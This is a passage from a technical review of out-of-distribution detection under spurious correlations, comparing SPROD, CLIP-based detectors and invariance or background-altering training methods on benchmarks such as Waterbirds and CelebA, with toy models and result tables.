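For any one prototype, Euclidean distance is therefore smaller exactly when the angle is smaller. The two measures can give different rankings only across prototypes of different lengths, and a prototype is shorter when the images used to compute it are more scattered.

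### The same distances through a softmax

Zohrabi and colleagues tested how much SPROD gains from scoring inputs by raw distance. They kept the embeddings and the refined prototypes but passed the negative distances through a softmax. Detection got much worse on the two-class datasets. It declined less on Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, which is consistent with older confidence scores doing better when there are many classes.

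The two-axis model doesn't predict this loss. After SPROD splits the prototypes, a bird at the centre of its group has a softmax confidence of 82%. The empty lake is equally close to the prototypes for waterbirds on water and landbirds on water, so its confidence is only 45%. A confidence threshold could easily separate the two.

Real embeddings must differ from the model in some way that hurts detection by confidence more than detection by distance. The difference may be variation among the birds. A duck that looks a little like a landbird could get a lower confidence than a distant unknown object, as in the earlier example with three coordinates. The paper's histograms show more overlap between known and unknown images in softmax scores than in distances, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

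Genç and colleagues found that training a backbone with prototypes brought no overall benefit, but they converted distances into probabilities before scoring. If this conversion hurt detection as much in their experiments as it did for SPROD on two classes, their comparison may have understated the benefit of prototypes. The harm was probably smaller, though, because their datasets had between 10 and 200 classes.

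### Image-text methods on Waterbirds

Zohrabi and colleagues also compared SPROD with several detectors built on image-text models. They ran SPROD on CLIP's image encoder and copied the other methods' results from their original papers. All the methods use the same version of CLIP. The last column gives the result for MCM, the simplest method of this kind, when the same paper also reports it.

| Method | Source of its additional information | AUROC / FPR@95 | MCM in the same paper |
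|---|---|---|---|
| CoVer | several corrupted copies of each image | 90.5 / 33.2 | 90.3 / 25.7 |
| NegLabel | names of things outside the known classes | 94.7 / 9.5 | 93.3 / 14.5 |
| MCM | none | 98.4 / 5.9 | – |
| Descriptions | class descriptions from a large language model | 98.6 / 4.6 | – |
| CMA | neutral phrases that don't name a class | 99.0 / 3.2 | – |
| SPROD | labelled training images | 99.0 / 2.9 | – |

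In the SPROD paper's table, SPROD and CMA have the same AUROC, 99.01%. The paper's text claims that SPROD beats CMA by 99.01% to 98.62%, but the table lists 98.62% for the method that uses class descriptions. SPROD's only remaining advantage in this comparison is an FPR@95 that is 0.28 points lower (2.94% against 3.22%).

Even that difference means little, because MCM's results vary so much between papers. SPROD's AUROC is 0.65 points above the highest of MCM's three and 8.7 points above the lowest. The fairest comparison is with the MCM result whose test set-up most resembles SPROD's. Running both methods on exactly the same images would show the actual difference between them.

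Until then, it is safer to compare each method with the MCM result from its own paper. In those comparisons, NegLabel raises AUROC by 1.4 points and lowers FPR@95 by about five points. CoVer raises AUROC by 0.2 points but accepts more unknown scenes than MCM does. SPROD has no such comparison.

A tie is still a respectable result for SPROD. The other method makes its prototypes from class names, without using the Waterbirds training photographs, so the bias in those photographs can't affect it. If SPROD does as well, the bias has done little to reduce its performance.

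With a good image-text model, class names alone seem to perform about as well as thousands of labelled photographs combined with a method designed to correct their bias. A user whose classes have clear names may therefore have little reason to collect the photographs. SPROD, however, also works with networks that have no text encoder and with classes that are hard to describe in words.

### Correlations inside CLIP

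CLIP's training data can still bias a prototype made from a class name, because photos of ducks often include water. The embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" may therefore partly represent water.

The two-axis model can show how large such a lean would have to be to cause trouble. Give the text prototype for waterbirds the coordinates (1, b) and the one for landbirds (−1, −b), where b measures how strongly CLIP has tied each name to its usual background. With only two names, MCM's score depends on the gap between an image's two cosine similarities. If we leave out a factor that is the same for every image, the gaps are:

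- For a waterbird on land, at (1, −1.5), the gap is (1 − 1.5b) / 1.80.
- For an empty lake, at (0, 1.5), the gap is 1.5b / 1.5 = b.

If b is 0, the lake is equally similar to both names. It gets a confidence of 50%, the lowest possible with two classes, so MCM rejects it easily. This may partly explain why MCM does well on empty scenes even though a softmax is usually a handicap with two classes. As b grows, the lake's score rises and the bird's score falls, and the lake scores higher than the bird when b exceeds about 0.30.

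In this model, b has the same effect as the bias that averaging adds to a class prototype. The owner of a detector can reduce the bias from averaging by collecting more images of waterbirds on land or by splitting the prototype. Neither step changes b, but rewording the phrase might.

The published figures constrain b only loosely. If half the birds in the test set were on the wrong background, an FPR@95 of 5.9% would mean that MCM accepted at least 90% of those birds while rejecting nearly all the empty scenes, which would make a strong link between "waterbird" and water unlikely. An FPR@95 of 25.7% is much more compatible with a strong link. Scoring each of the four groups separately would be more informative than either figure, as would comparing the phrase "waterbird" directly with pictures of empty lakes and empty forests.

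SPROD uses CLIP's image network, so it also inherits CLIP's biases. If that network gives a lot of weight to backgrounds, the four groups of birds lie further apart in its embeddings. SPROD can put a prototype in each group, but a waterbird in front of a car park would still be far from all four.

### Comparisons still missing

Zohrabi and colleagues did not test SPROD against PALM or Peng and colleagues' APEX, both of which train the backbone to form prototypes. Because SPROD accepts embeddings from any network, one could train a backbone with PALM or APEX on Waterbirds, split the resulting classes with SPROD, and compare the result with a frozen ResNet-50. However, if training relies on the water background to move every waterbird close to a single point, there may be no separate minority group left for SPROD to find.

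KNN should also be tested with several values of k. In UrbanCars, only 10 country cars appear with both urban cues. If k is larger than 10, the k-th neighbour of a new car of this kind may well come from another group, making the car look less familiar than it should. A smaller k might therefore remove part of SPROD's lead on that dataset.

SPROD also has no theory of when it should work. Zohrabi and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why distances do better than probabilities in their tests, and they give no condition under which classification errors will reveal the right groups. But users can count how many training images of each class lie closer to another class's mean, which shows in advance whether there are any errors to split by.

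## Removing spurious features before prototypes are computed

SPROD works on the embeddings its backbone supplies. If the backbone gives a waterbird on a lake and an empty lake the same embedding, every detector that works on embeddings gives them the same score, so SPROD cannot separate them wherever it places its prototypes.

The loss is usually partial. Suppose both coordinates in the two-axis model have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the known birds are split equally among the four groups, and the unknown images are split equally between empty lakes and empty forests. The table shows the best results any detector could get from the embeddings at three strengths of the core feature.

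| Core value a | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.96% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 92.6% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 63.5% | 92% |

SPROD's results on CelebA with ResNet-50 (61.6% and 93.7%) are close to the last row. A weak core feature would be enough to produce results like these, though the match doesn't prove that CelebA's core feature is weak.

Removing the background and splitting prototypes give different results on new backgrounds. With the background coordinate deleted and noise ignored, every waterbird has the value 1, every landbird −1 and every empty scene 0, so ordinary class means work at any correlation rate. Birds are 0 from the nearest mean and empty scenes are 1 from it. SPROD, which splits prototypes, gets the same distances on familiar backgrounds. But if a desert has a background value of −4, a waterbird in front of it is 2.5 from SPROD's nearest prototype,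 while it is still 0 from its class mean when the background coordinate is deleted.

Removing only part of a spurious feature can be enough. At r = 0.9, a detector with one prototype per class ranks minority birds and empty lakes correctly once s drops below 0.56a. Starting from s = 1.5 and a = 1, training would have to shrink the background's effect by about 63% while leaving the core feature unchanged. Shrinking both in proportion would not change the ranking.

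### Fine-tuning on the biased data

Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning, the obvious way to strengthen the core feature, generally made the empty scenes in Waterbirds harder to detect. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained backbone on the known classes. They tested frozen and fine-tuned versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 at correlation rates of r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, and give the results as a chart without exact figures. Fine-tuning hurt scores based on embeddings more than scores based on the classifier's output, while raising the correlation rate hurt the output-based scores more.

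One likely reason, which has little to do with backgrounds, is that training a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds doesn't reward it for preserving features that both have, such as feathers, eyes and beaks. These features would help to distinguish either class from an empty lake, which has none of them.

Suppose a third coordinate records them, with a value of b for every bird and 0 for an empty scene. As with the boat's hull and mast, one prototype per class is enough at r = 0.9 once b exceeds 1.73. If b is 2.5 in the pretrained backbone and fine-tuning halves it to 1.25, the detector stops working. A softmax score is affected less, because a coordinate shared by both classes cancels out of it. This explanation fits the reported pattern and would apply at r = 0.5 too, but the experiment doesn't test it.

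The exact figures for the frozen networks can be roughly compared with those for the ResNet-18s that Ming and colleagues fine-tuned on Waterbirds. At r = 0.9, energy had an AUROC of 69.4% on the frozen ResNet-18 and 79.8% on the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning may even help an output-based score. KNN and SPROD reached 93.9% and 98.3% on the frozen network, higher than any result Ming and colleagues report for spurious inputs on Waterbirds. Mahalanobis distance doesn't fit the pattern, with 74.4% on the frozen network at r = 0.9 and 82.7% on the fine-tuned ones at r = 0.7. The correlation rates differ, and the test images may too, so these comparisons are much weaker evidence than the chart.

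Zohrabi and colleagues also conclude that a smaller backbone reduces performance only slightly, which is true of SPROD but not of Mahalanobis distance or KNN. On frozen networks at r = 0.9, switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 lowers SPROD's AUROC only from 98.8% to 98.3%, but it lowers the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by almost 16 points and raises KNN's FPR@95 from 4.8% to 25.1%.

Most of the methods below fine-tune the backbone, so any benefit from removing the background has to outweigh the damage that fine-tuning does.

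### Training for invariance

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the original training set, so a network can get nearly all of them wrong with little increase in the average loss. The five robust training methods that Ming and colleagues tried penalise a network that does this.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

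min_w max_g E_g[ℓ(w; x, y)]

w stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the loss on one image and E_g for the average over group g. In practice, each group has a weight that grows when its loss is high, and the algorithm alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network. If waterbirds on land keep the highest loss, they can end up with most of the weight even though the group has only 56 images.

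Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment. Checking this directly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step, so Ming and colleagues used a common approximation:

min_Φ Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

R^e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the network, and w is a dummy multiplier on its output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero and the penalty is positive.

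The other three methods are similar. REx penalises differences in loss between environments. DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from the embedding, and trains the backbone to make those predictions fail. CDANN does the same within each class.

The table shows results for bald men on the grey-hair version of CelebA, averaged over four runs. Standard deviations follow the FPR@95 figures.

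| Training | FPR@95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 ± 4.1 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| IRM | 70.1 ± 3.7 | 82.7 | 96.0 |
| Group DRO | 68.8 ± 4.6 | 83.4 | 95.7 |
| REx | 72.4 ± 3.2 | 81.9 | 95.5 |
| DANN | 70.0 ± 7.5 | 82.3 | 96.3 |
| CDANN | 69.9 ± 4.2 | 82.9 | 94.7 |

Group DRO's improvement of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 3. The method also had the lowest FPR@95 on Waterbirds, so it may have a small real benefit, but these runs can't establish one.

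These results don't establish that invariance fails to help detection. Ming and colleagues report only average accuracy on the known classes, so it is unclear whether the objectives improved accuracy on the minority groups. They also used the energy score for every network, so we don't know how well distances to prototypes would have worked. All five objectives reward a network for labeling pictures of known classes correctly (or for hiding their environments), but a network can label every group perfectly and still encode the water behind the birds.

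DANN also has a problem when class and environment are correlated. In this dataset, an embedding that reveals hair colour can be used to predict gender with 83% accuracy. DANN therefore cannot remove all information about gender without also removing information about hair colour.

### Nuisance-aware training

Zhang and Ranganath's method avoids this conflict by breaking the correlation before removing the background. They call an irrelevant feature such as the background a nuisance. The method has three steps:

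1. Reweight the training images so that the nuisance no longer predicts the class.
2. Train the network on the weighted loss, with a penalty for any remaining dependence between embeddings and the nuisance.
3. Score new inputs on the resulting embeddings, for example by Mahalanobis distance.

A suitable weight for an image with class y and nuisance n is P(y) / P(y | n), which is large when the class is rare for that background. Applied to the original Waterbirds training set, it gives:

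| Group | Images | Weight per image | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |

After weighting, 26% of each class is on water. Land is still the more common background, but the background says nothing about the bird.

Weighting alone doesn't produce good prototypes, so the method also needs a penalty. If we apply the same weights to the class averages in the two-axis model with a = 1 and s = 1.5, both prototypes get a background value of −0.72. An empty forest is then 1.27 from the nearest prototype, while a waterbird on water is 2.22 from its own prototype. Although the prototypes no longer differ in background, the embeddings still vary with it, and that variation counts as unfamiliarity in the detector's score.

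The penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. For a batch of N images it can be estimated as

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

where K holds the similarities between all pairs of embeddings, L holds the similarities between their nuisance values, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and H subtracts averages. The result is high when images with similar backgrounds tend to have similar embeddings.

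When similarity is measured by a plain product, the simplest choice, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the nuisance and each embedding coordinate. In the two-axis model at r = 0.9, with equally common classes and backgrounds coded as +1 and −1, the covariance with the background is 1.5 for the spurious coordinate and 0.8 for the core coordinate. An unweighted penalty would therefore also push the network to discard information about the bird. Applying the weighting first reduces the core coordinate's covariance to zero, so the penalty acts only on the spurious coordinate.

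The weights and the penalty both require a nuisance value for every training image, which for Waterbirds means a water or land label on all 4,795 images. Class labels alone are not enough to estimate P(y | n). Like SPROD, the method also needs some minority images.

There is little evidence on how well the method works. Zohrabi and colleagues say it improves detection of unknown objects that share a nuisance with the training data. But for their own comparison on Waterbirds, they could tell from the method's published plots only that its AUROC was below 90% with ResNet-18 and Mahalanobis distance.

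### When nobody has labelled the background

The nuisance can be more complex than a simple label. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) develops a related algorithm, NuRD, for classifying known objects when the link between class and nuisance changes. One version reweights the data with an estimate of how well the nuisance predicts the class. Another estimates how images look for each combination of class and nuisance. Keeping equal numbers of images from each group instead would fail when the nuisance has many dimensions. With four groups, one could keep 56 images of each, but if the nuisance were the whole border of a photograph, nearly every image would be its own group.

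*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses knowledge of the core feature instead of knowledge of the nuisance. The method corrupts the core feature in the training images, then trains a model to predict the label from what remains. For instance, scrambling the parts of a bird photograph could destroy the bird's outline while leaving the colour and texture of the water. If the model can still tell waterbirds from landbirds, it must be using something other than the outline, and its predictions can stand in for P(y | n) in the weights.

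They applied the idea to Waterbirds, to sentence pairs and to chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. These tests measure classification under covariate shift, so it is an open question whether the corrupted images would give weights good enough for detecting unknown objects. The corruption must also be selective. Scrambling destroys the bird's outline but may leave its feather colours, which the weights would then treat as a nuisance.

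### Changing the backgrounds: BackMix

One can create new images of waterbirds on land instead of giving the existing 56 more weight. *BackMix* (Wang, 2025) does this by combining objects with backgrounds from other images and keeping the object's label. It needs no background labels and adds no computation when the trained model scores an input.

If every bird received a background drawn at random from the original training set, 26% of each class would have a water background. This is the same balance that the weights above produce, but it comes from new combinations of bird and background instead of a few heavily weighted photographs. The method would work even at r = 1, because landbird photographs could supply the land backgrounds.

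BackMix locates the object with class activation maps, which show the regions of an image that most increased the classifier's score for a class. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, the map may highlight the water instead of the bird. BackMix would then keep the water and replace the bird as background, which would strengthen the correlation it was meant to break. This risk is highest when the bias is strongest. The method does not prevent this failure, although a network pretrained on many kinds of objects may locate the bird well enough.

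According to the *BackMix* project page, backgrounds unrelated to any class can also serve as examples of unknown inputs. Using them this way trains the network to recognize when an image contains no bird, which ordinary fine-tuning does not.

BackMix can remove spurious features such as lakes and forests, and perhaps the second object in UrbanCars, since it stands beside the car. It can't separate gender from hair colour in a portrait, because both belong to the same person.

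### Mixing styles: NsED

NsED, a training method from 2025, changes an image's style without finding the object first. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly carry style, such as colour and contrast, while phases carry most of the layout. As Zohrabi and colleagues describe it, NsED combines the phases of one image with amplitudes mixed from several, and trains the network to minimise the worst classification error over the resulting versions.

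NsED mixes amplitudes and leaves phase unchanged, so it can only alter cues that depend on amplitude. A flat coloured background, as in ColorMNIST, shows up largely in the average level of each colour channel, which is the amplitude of the zero-frequency wave, so mixing amplitudes changes it directly. NsED can also make the water in a lake less blue, but the shoreline and the horizon depend on phase and stay where they were. For the same reason, it can't remove a bird feeder from a hummingbird picture or a second object from a street scene.

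### Erasing the object: KIRBY

KIRBY (2022) takes the reverse approach to BackMix. It uses class activation maps to find the regions that identify the class, erases them and fills the gaps with background-like content, so a waterbird on a lake becomes a roughly empty lake. It then trains a small rejection network to distinguish the embeddings of the original images from those of the altered ones. KIRBY keeps the backbone frozen, which avoids the harm from fine-tuning.

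This is close to an ideal source of spurious OOD examples, since the altered image keeps the original background but has no bird. It also requires no minority group, so the rejection network can learn at r = 1 that water without a bird is unknown. The network might still make mistakes on waterbirds on land, which were not in its training data.

KIRBY shares BackMix's weakness, but the outcome is worse. If the map highlights the water, KIRBY erases the water and leaves the bird. The rejection network then learns that a bird without its usual background is *unknown*, and rejects the minority birds that a good detector should accept. The network could also learn to recognise traces of the filling-in rather than the absence of a bird, so it might not reject an unedited photograph of a lake, which has no such traces. Even when neither problem occurs, the altered images contain no unfamiliar objects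 such as boats, so KIRBY trains a detector for missing objects rather than unfamiliar ones.

A different approach cleans each input as it arrives instead of changing the training. Projection Regret, from 2023, adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones, to move it closer to the known data. A large difference between the original and the result suggests an unknown object. The method then repeats the procedure to correct for differences that come only from the background. This requires no group labels, but running a diffusion model repeatedly for every image is much slower than measuring a few distances.

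### Retrained and frozen networks on Waterbirds

Zohrabi and colleagues collected published Waterbirds results for three methods that change training. The table also includes their own results for a frozen ResNet-18. ImOOD corrects a bias against rare classes, which is related to but different from the bias against rare groups.

| Method | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| BackMix with energy (WideResNet) | 80.6 | 81.7 |
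| ImOOD | 83.3 | 57.7 |
| Nuisance-aware training with Mahalanobis distance | below 90 | – |
| Frozen, Mahalanobis distance | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Frozen, KNN | 93.9 | 25.1 |
| Frozen, SPROD | 98.3 | 7.3 |

SPROD beats all three by a wide margin, but KNN on a frozen network also beats them, even though it has no defence against spurious features. So splitting the prototypes can't be the main cause of the gap. On this dataset, a good frozen embedding with a simple distance seems to help more than the published attempts at removing the bias.

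The exact gaps mean little because the figures come from different papers and networks. The BackMix results use only the energy score, which also does poorly on frozen networks. A fair test would take one pretrained backbone, fine-tune it with and without BackMix or the nuisance penalty, and score all versions by distance to class means. This would separate the benefit of removing the background from the harm from fine-tuning.

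### Deleting a direction from a frozen embedding

The background's influence on the embeddings can also be reduced without retraining. Subtracting the average embedding of waterbirds on land from that of waterbirds on water gives the approximate direction along which embeddings vary with background. One can then remove this direction from every embedding before computing prototypes.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on the smallest group. Suppose the two-axis model has r = 0.95, s = 1.5, the group sizes of the original training set, and 2,046 further coordinates of independent noise with variance 0.04. The deletion must reduce s to 0.53 or below for the ranking to be correct. It reduces s to about 0.57 using waterbirds alone, and to about 0.35 using the average of the estimates from waterbirds and landbirds. Real backgrounds don't lie along one line, so a single deletion would leave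 more of the background behind than it does in this model.

The procedure needs background labels for only some of the images, and a few hundred from the right groups could be enough. Its main risk is deleting part of the core feature. If waterbirds on land are mostly ducks and those on water mostly gulls, the estimated direction will also contain the difference between ducks and gulls.

### Prototype ensembles and other classification methods

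Many recent methods aim for good accuracy on every group but have not been tested on unknown classes. Some of them produce prototypes or identify minority images, and an out-of-distribution detector could use either.

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson et al., 2025) replaces a network's last layer with several prototype classifiers. Each classifier learns to focus on different features and samples, so some should suit rare groups without anyone having to define those groups. On nine datasets, the ensemble often had higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods.

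Turning the ensemble into a detector would require a rule for combining its members' distances, and that rule could determine whether the ensemble's diversity helps or hurts detection. Suppose one member uses only the core coordinate and another uses only the background, each with well-placed prototypes. A waterbird on land is at distance 0 from the nearest prototype in both members. An empty lake is at distance 1 in the core member and 0 in the background member. If the detector takes the smaller distance, the lake and the bird both score 0, but if it takes the larger one, the lake scores 1 and can be told apart from the bird.

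*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) adapts image-text models while tuning less than 0.01% of their parameters, and needs no group labels in training. Its reported gains are in worst-group accuracy, but it could also be useful for detection. Because it changes very little of the network, it may preserve more of the features that full fine-tuning loses. It also improves the identification of minority images, which SPROD fails to identify when classifying images by class means produces no errors.

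*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) addresses a problem closer to how detectors are used in practice, where new classes appear while the known ones also change, and presents a solution with theoretical guarantees. ("Background" in the title refers to the distribution of the known classes, not to scenery.) Unlike most of the detectors above, domain adaptation methods learn from unlabelled data collected under the new conditions.

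### What each method requires

| Method | Information beyond class labels | What it trains | Evidence on spurious OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | group of every image | whole network | no clear gain |
| IRM, REx, DANN, CDANN | environment of every image | whole network | no clear gain |
| Nuisance-aware training | nuisance value of every image | whole network | AUROC below 90% on Waterbirds |
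| BackMix | none | whole network | AUROC of 80.6% on Waterbirds |
| NsED | none | whole network | no Waterbirds figure in the comparison above |
| KIRBY | none | small rejection network | no Waterbirds figure in the comparison above |
| Diverse Prototypical Ensembles | none about groups | last layer | classification only |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | no group labels in training | under 0.01% of parameters | classification only |
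| SPROD | none | nothing | five benchmarks |

The methods that use background labels can target any cue that somebody has thought to label, including gender in portraits. The methods without such labels rely on an assumption about where the cue is. BackMix assumes that it lies outside the object, NsED that it is a matter of style, and SPROD that it causes classification errors. A user who knows what the spurious feature looks like can choose accordingly, but one who doesn't has no way of telling from the training accuracy which assumption holds.
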